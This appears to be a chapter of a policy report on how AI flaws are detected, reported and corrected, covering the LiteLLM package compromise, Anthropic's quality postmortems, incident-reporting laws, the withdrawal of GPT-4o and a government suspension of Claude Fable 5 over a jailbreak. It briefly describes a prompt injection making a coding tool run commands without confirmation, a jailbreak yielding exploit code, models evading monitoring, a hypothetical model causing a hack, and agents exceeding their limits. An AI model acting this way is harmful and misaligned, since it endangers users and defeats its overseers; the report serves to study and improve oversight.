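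A similar attack did succeed in March 2026. LiteLLM is an open-source package that programmers use to connect their software to language models, and many other packages depend on it. On 24 March an intruder published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. These versions could collect cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets from the computers that ran them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the intruder probably obtained its publishing credentials through a compromised security scanner that LiteLLM used.

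Sources disagree on how long the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* says 46, during which it counted 46,996 downloads. PyPI (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible, because FutureSearch's log of its investigation shows that it downloaded an infected copy at 11:58, half an hour after the supposed removal at 11:25. PyPI also says that people and automated systems installed LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute and that 40 to 50 per cent of those installations took the newest version. Over the longer period, those rates imply about 100,000 to 130,000 malicious downloads.

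The number of affected companies was probably much lower than the number of downloads, because automated systems may install the same package many times a day. But a single download could be serious. One of the two versions ran its malicious code during installation, before the programmer had used LiteLLM. Even after the packages were removed from PyPI, the stolen passwords would keep working until their owners changed them.

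A bug in the malware helped expose the attack by making it start copies of itself until the computer ran out of resources. Investigators at FutureSearch first suspected that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got stuck in a loop.

### Model errors, software faults and stolen credentials

These failures are good evidence of how far a fault can spread through connected systems. CrowdStrike's was a software fault, and the other three involved credentials that intruders stole or misused. None began with a model giving a wrong answer, so they don't show how often an agent's own mistakes will spread in the same way.

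AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a bulletin about two of Amazon's coding tools, describes a case closer to a model flaw. A security researcher had shown that the tools were open to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. If a developer had the assistant open a malicious file, the model could follow the hidden instructions, and the tools let it run some commands without asking the developer first. Changing the software to require confirmation for those commands would have limited the damage, even if the model still treated text in a file as instructions.

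The cause determines which repair will work. Replacing Drift's model would not have stopped anyone holding a stolen token. Good password security does not stop an agent from deleting the wrong table in a database it has permission to edit. A provider can roll back a model that makes such mistakes, but the firm still has to restore its data.

### How much access firms give agents

Most adoption surveys measure whether a firm uses AI but provide little information about how deeply the firm has integrated it. A firm that lets staff ask a chatbot for ideas counts the same as one that lets an agent pay invoices. To measure depth, researchers would need to know what share of an agent's actions take effect without approval and what the agent could affect if it went wrong.

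The incidents give some idea of how much access firms have granted. Cloudflare used the Drift chatbot to let website visitors get in touch, but the chatbot's credential could export the text of Cloudflare's support cases. Hundreds of other organisations had connected Drift to their records. After the breach, Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from Salesforce, issued new credentials and began changing them weekly. It advised other firms to give each service only the access it needs. Breach reports are a biased sample, though, because firms that gave Drift limited access had little to report.

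LiteLLM is a better measure of one kind of trust, namely how readily programmers accept new code without reviewing it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended directly on LiteLLM, and 2,054 (88 per cent) would have accepted a malicious version. The rest required an older version or set an upper limit. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the software, used pinned components and was safe.

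The 88 per cent figure overstates how many products were exposed, because a company can use a lock file, a record of exact versions, to keep an old version of LiteLLM even when a package would accept a newer one. It also understates the spread, because FutureSearch did not count packages that depended on LiteLLM only through another package. Neither figure measures how freely the finished products let a model act.

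The settings that agent makers choose also affect how much access firms grant. OpenAI, for example, switched dots on by default for large business customers. Requiring users to confirm each payment helps protect them against mistaken purchases, but it would not stop a dot with access to an inbox from sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

### Which harms depend on reach and which on depth

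The harm from persuasion, bad health advice and emotional dependence is mainly a matter of consumer reach. A chatbot without access to other systems can still encourage a delusion or tell someone to stop taking a medicine, and this can do harm if the person believes it. Limiting what GPT-4o could do in other software would not have made its flattery less harmful.

These harms can also occur much more often than one time in a million. A political slant might affect every answer on a subject. If the slant changed the opinion of one in 1,000 users, a chatbot with 500 million users would change the opinions of 500,000 people. An office agent that processes invoices has few opportunities to influence political opinions, however many accounts it controls.

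Wide consumer reach may do less harm than deep integration because people, unlike most software, can doubt a bad answer, check it with a doctor or forget about it. People in distress may be less able to do so.

Depth of integration matters more for code, finance and infrastructure, where one output can affect people who never used the model. A developer may accept a faulty line of code once, and the program then runs it for every customer. An agent that uses the wrong exchange rate can make thousands of wrong payments in one batch. In a power grid or an airline's crew-tracking system, a single failure can stop a service that people cannot easily replace.

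Firms can limit such harms in ways that a chatbot's users cannot. A bank can cap the size of a payment, record every transaction and reverse some mistakes. A software company can test code before running it. These checks reduce the share of faulty outputs that take effect. In the invented example, they would make the agent safer than the chatbot if they caught more than 99.95 per cent of its faults. They help much less against leaks, because a firm cannot take back a password or a medical history once someone has stolen it.

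Some harms can come from either wide consumer use or deep integration. A patient who asks a chatbot about a dose risks mainly their own health, so the total harm depends on how many patients ask. If a hospital lets an agent update doses in its records, one error could affect every patient on a ward. Fraud can work through persuasive messages to millions of people or through one agent with access to a company's bank account.

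The documented cases do not cleanly separate depth of integration from reach, because the products involved were also widely used. Drift had hundreds of business customers, and CrowdStrike's update affected millions of computers. If only one airline had installed Falcon, the same fault would have stranded that airline's passengers and hardly anyone else. The formula multiplies the number of uses by the number of people each faulty output affects, so a product for which both are high can do more harm than one for which only one is high.

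Personal agents could combine consumer reach and deep integration on a larger scale. Suppose 10 million people each have an agent that takes 20 actions a day without confirmation. If one action in a million is faulty, there would be 200 faulty actions a day. If each faulty action affected only the owner's calendar, 200 people a day would be affected. If each sent a private document to the owner's 200 email contacts, 40,000 people a day would receive something they should not have seen.

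## How long a flaw goes unrecognised

A provider can start repairing a flaw in its model only once someone able to act has recognised it, however deeply the model is connected to other systems. When a product has more users, its provider receives reports of a flaw sooner, but the flaw also does more harm each hour it goes unfixed.

### Reports needed for recognition

Suppose a provider recognises a flaw after k reports, and users report a share r of the harmful interactions. On average, the number of harmful interactions before recognition is:

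**harmful interactions before recognition = k ÷ r**

If recognising a flaw takes 100 reports and users report one harmful interaction in 1,000 (both figures are invented), about 100,000 harmful interactions happen first. The number of users doesn't change this total, but a larger audience reaches it sooner.

The number of users does affect the harm done during the correction. Suppose the flaw causes 100,000 harmful interactions a day, takes one day to recognise, and stays live for everyone until the end of a 24-hour rollback. There are then 100,000 harmful interactions before recognition and another 100,000 during the rollback. With ten times as many users, recognition takes only 2.4 hours, so there are still 100,000 before it, but the rollback adds a million. The total rises from 200,000 to 1.1 million, a factor of five and a half.

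Late reports have the same effect as a slow rollback. If every report came 30 days after the harmful interaction, the smaller product would cause an extra 3 million harmful interactions before the developer recognised the flaw, and the larger one 30 million. Staff also need time to read reports and agree that something is wrong. Users complained about GPT-4o's flattery immediately, but OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem.

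The formula assumes that all reports go to the same place. If 50 companies build products on one model, and each waits for 100 reports from its own customers before it contacts the provider, up to 5 million harmful interactions could happen first.

The share r also depends on the flaw. A programmer whose code stops working has a reason to complain, but someone who enjoyed a flattering answer does not. If users reported only one harmful interaction in 100,000, the provider would recognise the flaw after 10 million of them. If nobody reported any, the provider would have to find the flaw some other way.

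### When other complaints hide the flaw

The formula also assumes that the provider can tell which reports concern the flaw, but in practice those reports arrive mixed with complaints about everything else. Suppose the smaller product receives 100 reports of the flaw a day and 10,000 other complaints. If the other complaints are independent of one another, their daily number typically varies by about 100, the square root of 10,000, so an extra 100 would not stand out.

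Over a longer period, the extra complaints add up faster than the random variation. After nine days there would be 900 extra complaints, compared with a typical variation of 300, which would rarely happen by chance. But by then there would have been 900,000 harmful interactions, nine times as many as the simple formula predicts. With ten times as many users, by the same calculation, the flaw would be recognised after nine-tenths of a day, again after 900,000 harmful interactions.

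Real complaints are not independent, because a price rise or an outage can annoy many users at once. If such events move total complaints up or down by 5 per cent for weeks at a time, a flaw that adds 1 per cent is very hard to detect, however many users there are.

Sorting complaints by symptom can help reveal a flaw. If only 20 of the 10,000 complaints usually mention foreign characters in an English answer, 100 more would stand out on the first day. Sorting helps much less when the only symptom is that answers seem worse, because people make that complaint about every chatbot.

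### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how complaints about worse answers from Claude led the company to find three separate faults, all in the software and servers that run the models rather than in the weights.

| Fault | Went live | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September, reaching all of Anthropic's own platform by 16 September |
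| Stray characters and syntax errors in answers | 25 August | 2 September |
| Errors in choosing the next word | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

Some users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent.

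The first fault sent 0.8 per cent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer inputs. On 29 August a change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers aggravated the fault, which affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Complaints jumped on the 29th, but staff did not immediately connect them with such a routine change.

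A small share of requests can affect a large share of users. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even at the initial rate of 0.8 per cent, someone who sent 45 requests would have had a 30 per cent chance of this if each had been routed independently. But follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, which made the complaints look contradictory.

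The second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third came from a bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code for Google's AI chips. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until Anthropic removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could then work one time and fail the next, and the bug could behave differently when engineers switched on debugging tools.

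Before releasing changes, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the model, and gives the new version to a small group first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An average score can also hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a model completes 80 per cent of test tasks on the right server and 60 per cent on the wrong one. Sending 0.8 per cent of requests to the wrong server lowers the average by 0.16 percentage points, well below the sampling error of a 1,000-task test, which is about 1.3 points.

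Complaints were little help at first because each fault had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not examine many of the bad answers.

The routing fault was live for 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix, compared with eight days for the stray characters. The stray characters were an unusual symptom, which probably made that fault easier to identify, but Anthropic was also already investigating by late August. On 12 September, 38 days after the routing fault went live, Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes.

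Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous quality checks on its live systems, and better tools for investigating users' reports. It described the faults as a loss of quality and reported no injuries. Dangerous answers might have prompted faster action, but a fault that caused them in so few requests could have been just as hard to trace.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

About six months later, Anthropic was again investigating complaints that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The API was unaffected.

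In the first change, on 4 March, Anthropic deliberately reduced the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, because long reasoning sometimes made Claude Code appear frozen. Its tests had suggested that answers would be only slightly worse and much faster. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and it reversed the change on 7 April, after 34 days. Anthropic seems to have spent much of that time deciding whether the complaints outweighed the gain in speed.

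The second was a bug that went live on 26 March. Anthropic had meant the software to delete Claude's old reasoning only once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software kept deleting it at every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April, after 15 days.

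On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to Claude's system prompt limiting the length of its answers. Weeks of internal testing had found no decline in quality. During the investigation, engineers ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. On one test, the instruction lowered the score by 3 per cent. Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April, after four days.

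The improvements promised in 2025 had not solved the problem. Anthropic again struggled to separate the early complaints from normal variation, and its own tests did not at first reproduce the faults. Anthropic found the third change quickly, which is more encouraging because testing could isolate one instruction and did not depend on complaints about it. Both accounts come from a company that chose to publish its mistakes, so they are poor evidence of how quickly other providers recognise theirs.

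### Who notices which flaws

**Provider monitoring** covers the most interactions. An automated classifier can check each answer for known problems, such as instructions for making a weapon, but not for unknown ones. O'Brien and colleagues warn that developers may have more data than they can analyse, and that skilled attackers or the models themselves may evade monitoring. False alarms are also a problem, since a classifier that checks a billion messages a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000 produces 100,000 false alarms daily.

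Monitoring also tends to miss harm that develops slowly. A person may become dependent on a chatbot over two months without any single conversation looking alarming. To detect this, the provider would have to follow the same people over time, which is harder while protecting their privacy. Some effects, such as a lost job or a divorce, never appear in the chat.

User complaints can reveal faults that no one anticipated, as they did with Claude, but people are unlikely to complain about flaws they like, such as flattery. Complaints also miss flaws visible only across many answers. Suppose a model recommends 52 per cent of men for a job interview and 50 per cent of equally qualified women. A rejected woman sees only her own result, so she cannot tell that the model favours men.

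**Outside researchers** can look for such a pattern by sending the model CVs that differ only in the name. They would need about 10,000 answers for each sex to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a two-point gap. Researchers usually cannot see private conversations, and many providers' terms may discourage them from running tests. They also may not know what they are testing, because none of the nine API providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample disclosed how it had routed a request. A researcher who got a bad answer from Sonnet 4 in August 2025 could not have told whether it came from the wrong server.

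**Journalists** can connect cases that look unrelated to the people involved, and can interview relatives and former employees. The New York Times did this with mental health crises among ChatGPT users. Such an investigation can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is, because reporters rely on people who are willing to talk. Journalists are also less likely to pursue a flaw that wastes ten minutes for each of a million people. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers treat news reports as a source of monitoring data. In their hypothetical example, a company learns from the press that its model is helping to destabilise a government.

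**Courts** usually act last, since someone must first suffer harm, suspect the model and bring a case. Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok's sexualised images nearly eleven months after the surge began. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, which may reveal when its staff first knew of a flaw. Courts are unlikely to hear about harms that are too small to sue over or that nobody has traced to a model.

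### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Governments have begun to require AI companies to report serious incidents within a fixed time. Most of these deadlines start only after the company has recognised that an incident happened.

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becoming aware that the model caused it or may have done |
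| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
| Both state laws, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovering that the incident poses this risk |

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice supplies the details. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on severity, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The two-day limit in the table comes from ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy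 Analysis* (2025). BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

The European Commission's draft guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), explain that the Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems include some used in hiring and education. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main requirements for many of them to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

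California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). On 10 November, New York opened a portal for registration and reports, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

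A shorter reporting deadline does not reduce the time a company takes to discover an incident. If discovery took 30 days, the company would have until day 45 to report to California and until day 33 to report to New York. A company that monitors its models poorly may also have less to report. New York's law partly addresses the delay by starting the deadline once a company has enough facts, even if the company puts off a formal decision, but the company still has to learn those facts. The EU code goes further by requiring signatories to watch news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other companies a clear way to report problems.

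Early monitoring also preserves evidence. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that signs of a developing incident are often scattered, and that companies may have lost or overwritten them by the time they notice the incident.

Both state laws cover only extreme cases. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and California's definition is the same. The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except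 in a test designed to provoke such deception. Neither GPT-4o's flattery nor Claude's faults would clearly qualify. The EU code is broader, since serious harm to one person's health can count.

In both states, members of the public can also report a suspected incident, so officials may hear of one before the company recognises it. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, although officials can share them with other government bodies. California will publish annual anonymised summaries from 2027, and New York from 2028. If one company reports a flaw, another whose model has the same flaw may therefore learn nothing useful from the report.

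## Rolling back, restricting and withdrawing a model

A provider can switch off a hosted model within hours of recognising a flaw, but this also ends every harmless use. Providers therefore have good reason to look for a narrower correction first. How long a correction takes depends on whether they have a safe replacement, whether customers can manage without the model, and whether the people involved agree that there is a fault.

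### The range of corrections

O'Brien and colleagues sort corrections to hosted models into five groups: limits on who can use the model, limits on how much they can use it, limits on what it can do, limits on what customers may use it for, and shutdown. The table lists retraining and rollback separately because they work differently. Published cases include few measured speeds, so most of the times in the table are rough estimates.

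| Correction | Time to take effect | Main cost | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block some users, or admit only approved ones | Minutes, if the provider can identify them | Innocent users may lose access | The flaw, for everyone who still has access |
| Cap requests or the number of users | Minutes to hours | Long tasks and busy products stall | The same failure rate for each request |
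| Filter answers or switch off features | Hours for a simple change, weeks for a new classifier | Harmless requests fail too | The flaw in the weights, and any wording the filter misses |
| Retrain the model | Days to months | Testing, and the risk of new faults | Abilities that training hides but does not remove |
| Ban high-stakes uses | Days or longer, because customers have to comply | Customers lose a service they may need | The flaw in permitted uses, and customers who ignore the ban |
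| Roll back to an earlier version | About a day for GPT-4o | Users lose improvements | Flaws in the earlier version |
| Shut the model down | Minutes to hours | Every user loses the model | Harm already done, and copies the provider does not control |

The best choice depends on the flaw. If an agent is deleting customers' records, its provider can cut off its access to other software and leave the chat running. Cutting off that access would not stop a chatbot from encouraging delusions, which would take a filter, a new system prompt or a different model.

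Providers can also combine a quick measure with a slower one. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which limits the immediate damage, from remediation, which fixes the cause. Suppose a flaw causes 1,000 harmful interactions a day and retraining takes 14 days. Without containment, the flaw would cause 14,000 harmful interactions. A filter that started after six hours and caught 80 per cent of them would reduce the total to 3,000. Shutting the model down after six hours would reduce it to 250, but all users would lose access for nearly two weeks.

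### Preparing for a correction

O'Brien and colleagues divide the work of correcting a released model into four stages. In preparation, the company decides which events should trigger a correction, who can order one, and what customers will use in the meantime. In monitoring, it gathers evidence of problems. In execution, staff judge how serious the problem is, alert the authorities and the customers most at risk, and apply the correction. In follow-up, the company decides whether the model is safe to restore, ideally with outside testers, and works out why its earlier checks failed.

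Preparation can save hours in a crisis. In one hypothetical case, a model starts at 1 a.m. to give answers unrelated to users' questions. Once users have marked more than 3 per cent of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic rule cuts off everyone except a few essential customers. By 5 a.m. the night team has concluded that there has been a hack, but does not know who or what is behind it. The company's plan already gives the team authority to shut the model down, so it does so without waking the chief executive. Only afterwards does the team find out that the model itself was responsible for the hack.

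Some failures happen too fast for people to stop. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. An automatic rule can act in time, but it can also shut down a model that is working properly, and it responds only to what it measures. A rule triggered by too many unsatisfactory answers would probably not have stopped GPT-4o's flattery, because users tended to like it.

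### Why a quick technical step can take a long time

The provider may have no safe earlier version to return to. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025, for example, the version it restored was also sycophantic. A company that finds a dangerous tendency in one model may have to test all its older models for it before offering any as a replacement.

Customers may also depend on the model for something urgent. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and safety-critical customers agree on a fallback in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. They also warn that contracts guaranteeing a minimum time in service give the provider a financial reason to restore a dangerous model early, so they propose exceptions for emergencies.

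A company that withdraws a model can lose sales, have to pay refunds and permanently lose customers. Those customers may go to a competitor that keeps a model with the same flaw available. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI companies could share the losses through a mutual insurance fund, as shipowners do. They argue from incentives and do not measure how long concern about revenue has delayed any actual withdrawal.

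### The removal and return of GPT-4o

Users strongly resisted when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users had no notice period. GPT-4o and several other models disappeared from each account as soon as it received GPT-5, and old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. GPT-4o was still available through the API.

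OpenAI removed GPT-4o because it wanted to spare users a confusing list of models by having GPT-5 choose a suitable one for each question. It did not present the removal as a safety measure, but it had acknowledged the week before that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependence, so the removal also took away a model with a known flaw.

The next day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could choose it again. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, he wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technologies, and that suddenly removing models they relied on for work had been "a mistake".

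Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from between 6 and 14 August. About 13 per cent described relying on the model for work or other practical tasks, and 27 per cent expressed an emotional attachment to it. One user called it a partner in a creative business, while others mourned it as a friend. Posts that complained about losing the choice of model were more likely to mention users' rights. Lai treats this as an association, not proof of cause.

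The posts came from only 381 accounts, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so they cannot show how common either feeling was. They do help explain why OpenAI reversed its decision so quickly, since the people who objected included paying customers who complained publicly and immediately. Users whom GPT-4o had harmed had less reason to join a campaign about it, and some may not have known they had been harmed.

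Users' attachment to a chatbot is a particular problem when the chatbot's flaw is that it encourages emotional dependence, because the users most affected may fight hardest to keep it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. But not everyone who wanted GPT-4o back was harmfully dependent on it. Some had built working methods around it and needed time to change them.

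OpenAI gave similar reasons for restoring the model: some subscribers needed more time to move their work, and some preferred its warmth. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving 15 days' notice although Altman had promised "plenty". By then OpenAI had made its newer models warmer and easier to customise, and few people still chose GPT-4o. The announcement does not mention the model's failures with delusion or dependence, so it is weak evidence that safety concerns led to the retirement.

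The first removal took effect as accounts received GPT-5, but the full withdrawal will have taken more than 17 months. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The last dated text versions on OpenAI's retirement list remain in the API until 14 January 2027. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported three days before the February retirement that some users were looking for substitutes.

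### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic faced the opposite pressure in June 2026, when the US government forced it to restrict a model that the company considered safe. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards for general use, while Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations for cybersecurity defence.

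At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

The government had ordered an immediate restriction on some users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A provider can limit a restriction to one group of users only if it can identify who belongs to that group.

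The dispute concerned a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic argued that this gave attackers nothing new. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It also objected that if regulators treated every narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall, companies could hardly release new models, since all known safeguards have weaknesses.

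There was still a case for caution. Anthropic describes the model without Fable's safeguards as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Three days after release, a small gap in the safeguards might have been the first sign of a larger one. Anthropic's comparison shows the reported technique gave attackers little extra help, but it does not rule out a more harmful technique. The company also had a commercial interest in describing the fault as minor.

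Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available during the suspension. Customers could switch to one of those or to a competitor, but Anthropic did not report in its announcements how many did. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June. On 30 June the Department of Commerce lifted the controls on both models, according to a notice from Anthropic that Willison (2026) quotes. The controls had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 returned to users on 1 July, although access through other companies' cloud platforms took longer to restore.

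Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic reports that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong.

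Here the disagreement delayed the model's return but not its withdrawal, because the government could act first and discuss the evidence later. If Anthropic alone had decided, it would probably have kept the model available while it improved the classifier. To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points: how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would presumably score low on added capability.

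### Why nobody can recall open weights

Someone who runs downloaded weights sends the developer no requests, so the developer has nothing to block. The weights can also run on a computer with no internet connection. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework for this reason.

Asking people to delete their copies of a model does not take it out of circulation. Suppose a million people each have a copy and 99 per cent delete it. Ten thousand copies remain, and anyone who has one can upload it again. The same is true of stolen weights.

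People also make new models from the original weights by fine-tuning them for a particular job, compressing them to fit on a laptop or merging them with another model's weights. These derivatives have different names and files, so a website that removes the original may not find them all. Repairing the original does not change the derivatives.

Governments and cloud companies still have some control over large-scale use of open-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues note that most large AI deployments run on cloud companies' computers, and a cloud company could cut off a customer who was running a dangerous open-weight model for thousands of people. Investigators would first have to trace the harm to that customer. Someone running a small model at home would be much harder to find or stop.

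Supporters of open release reply that it lets outsiders find and fix flaws that the developer missed or ignored. Outsiders can examine the weights, repeat a test on exactly the same version and publish a corrected model without waiting for the developer. Users of GPT-4o and Fable 5 lost those models overnight, which people who run their own copies avoid.

This reply is most convincing for accidental faults. A clinic whose model gives wrong doses will probably install a corrected version if it hears about one. Someone who uses a model to write malware does not want a correction, and can keep the old copy or train the new one to behave like it. Public discovery of a flaw may therefore help attackers even after someone has published a fix. O'Brien and colleagues accept that outsiders need more than superficial access to advanced models, and suggest looking for ways to provide it while keeping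 the developer in control.

### Who can order a withdrawal

Providers usually decide when to withdraw a model, but in the European Union the European Commission can now overrule them. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models, require corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). National authorities are responsible for most other AI systems.

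After several incidents in which AI agents exceeded their limits, the Commission told reporters that in extreme cases it can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model (reported in etailment's *EU-Kommission*, 2026). It is building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, which would make it less dependent on companies' own accounts in disputes about faults.

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it sent companies formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, one about safety, security and the monitoring of models after release, and one to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. If the answers are not good enough, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

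Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that these requests are neither findings of wrongdoing nor penalties. On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had not publicly ordered any company to withdraw a general-purpose model. Six weeks is much longer than the few hours Anthropic took to suspend Fable 5, but the requests were routine and do not show how fast the Commission would act in an emergency.

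The Commission's powers also cover open-weight models. Arab 48 notes that an open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk from the Act's safety duties. An order could make the developer stop distributing such a model in the EU, but it could not delete the copies people already had. Models released before August 2025 have a transition period.

The United States restricted Fable 5 with a directive under its export controls, which are meant to limit what foreigners can obtain. Americans lost access too only because Anthropic could not separate them from other users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of these controls on advanced AI. Anthropic says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. *Brussels Gains New AI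 Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that, as of late July, US lawmakers had proposed but not enacted a "kill switch" requirement, under which developers would have to be able to suspend or shut down their models in the face of severe risks.

The EU's new ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images also lets authorities act against particular products, whatever model they are built on. National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can also go to court. The Brussels Times reports that on 2 December 2026, the ban's first day, the Commission used a separate law to ask Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to stop "nudification" apps from spreading through their services. App stores and search engines can make such an app harder to find even when its maker ignores the ban.

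## Recalls of drugs, vehicles and medical devices compared with AI withdrawals

Makers of drugs, cars and medical devices have sometimes taken ten years to act on a dangerous fault, while AI companies have corrected several known flaws within days or weeks. Much of the difference is because hosted models are software, which a provider can replace remotely. But replacing a model quickly does not help anyone recognise a fault sooner or agree that it needs correcting.

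### Four dates for each case

Recall latency is the time from the first sign of a defect to the product's withdrawal or repair. Four dates make cases comparable. The first sign is the earliest complaint, test or accident later found to involve the defect. Recognition comes when someone able to act accepts that the product may be unsafe. The decision comes when the company or regulator commits to withdrawing or repairing it, and completion comes when users no longer have the defective version.

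The first sign of harm looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time, because investigators pick it out from many complaints that led nowhere. The date when the harm was recognized is even harder to establish, because a company facing lawsuits has a reason to claim a later date and its opponents an earlier one.

### Drugs

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers medicines withdrawn from the market, nearly all of them between 1953 and 2013. The median delay from the first published report of harm to the first withdrawal in any country was six years, and for a quarter of the drugs it was at least 15 years. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years.

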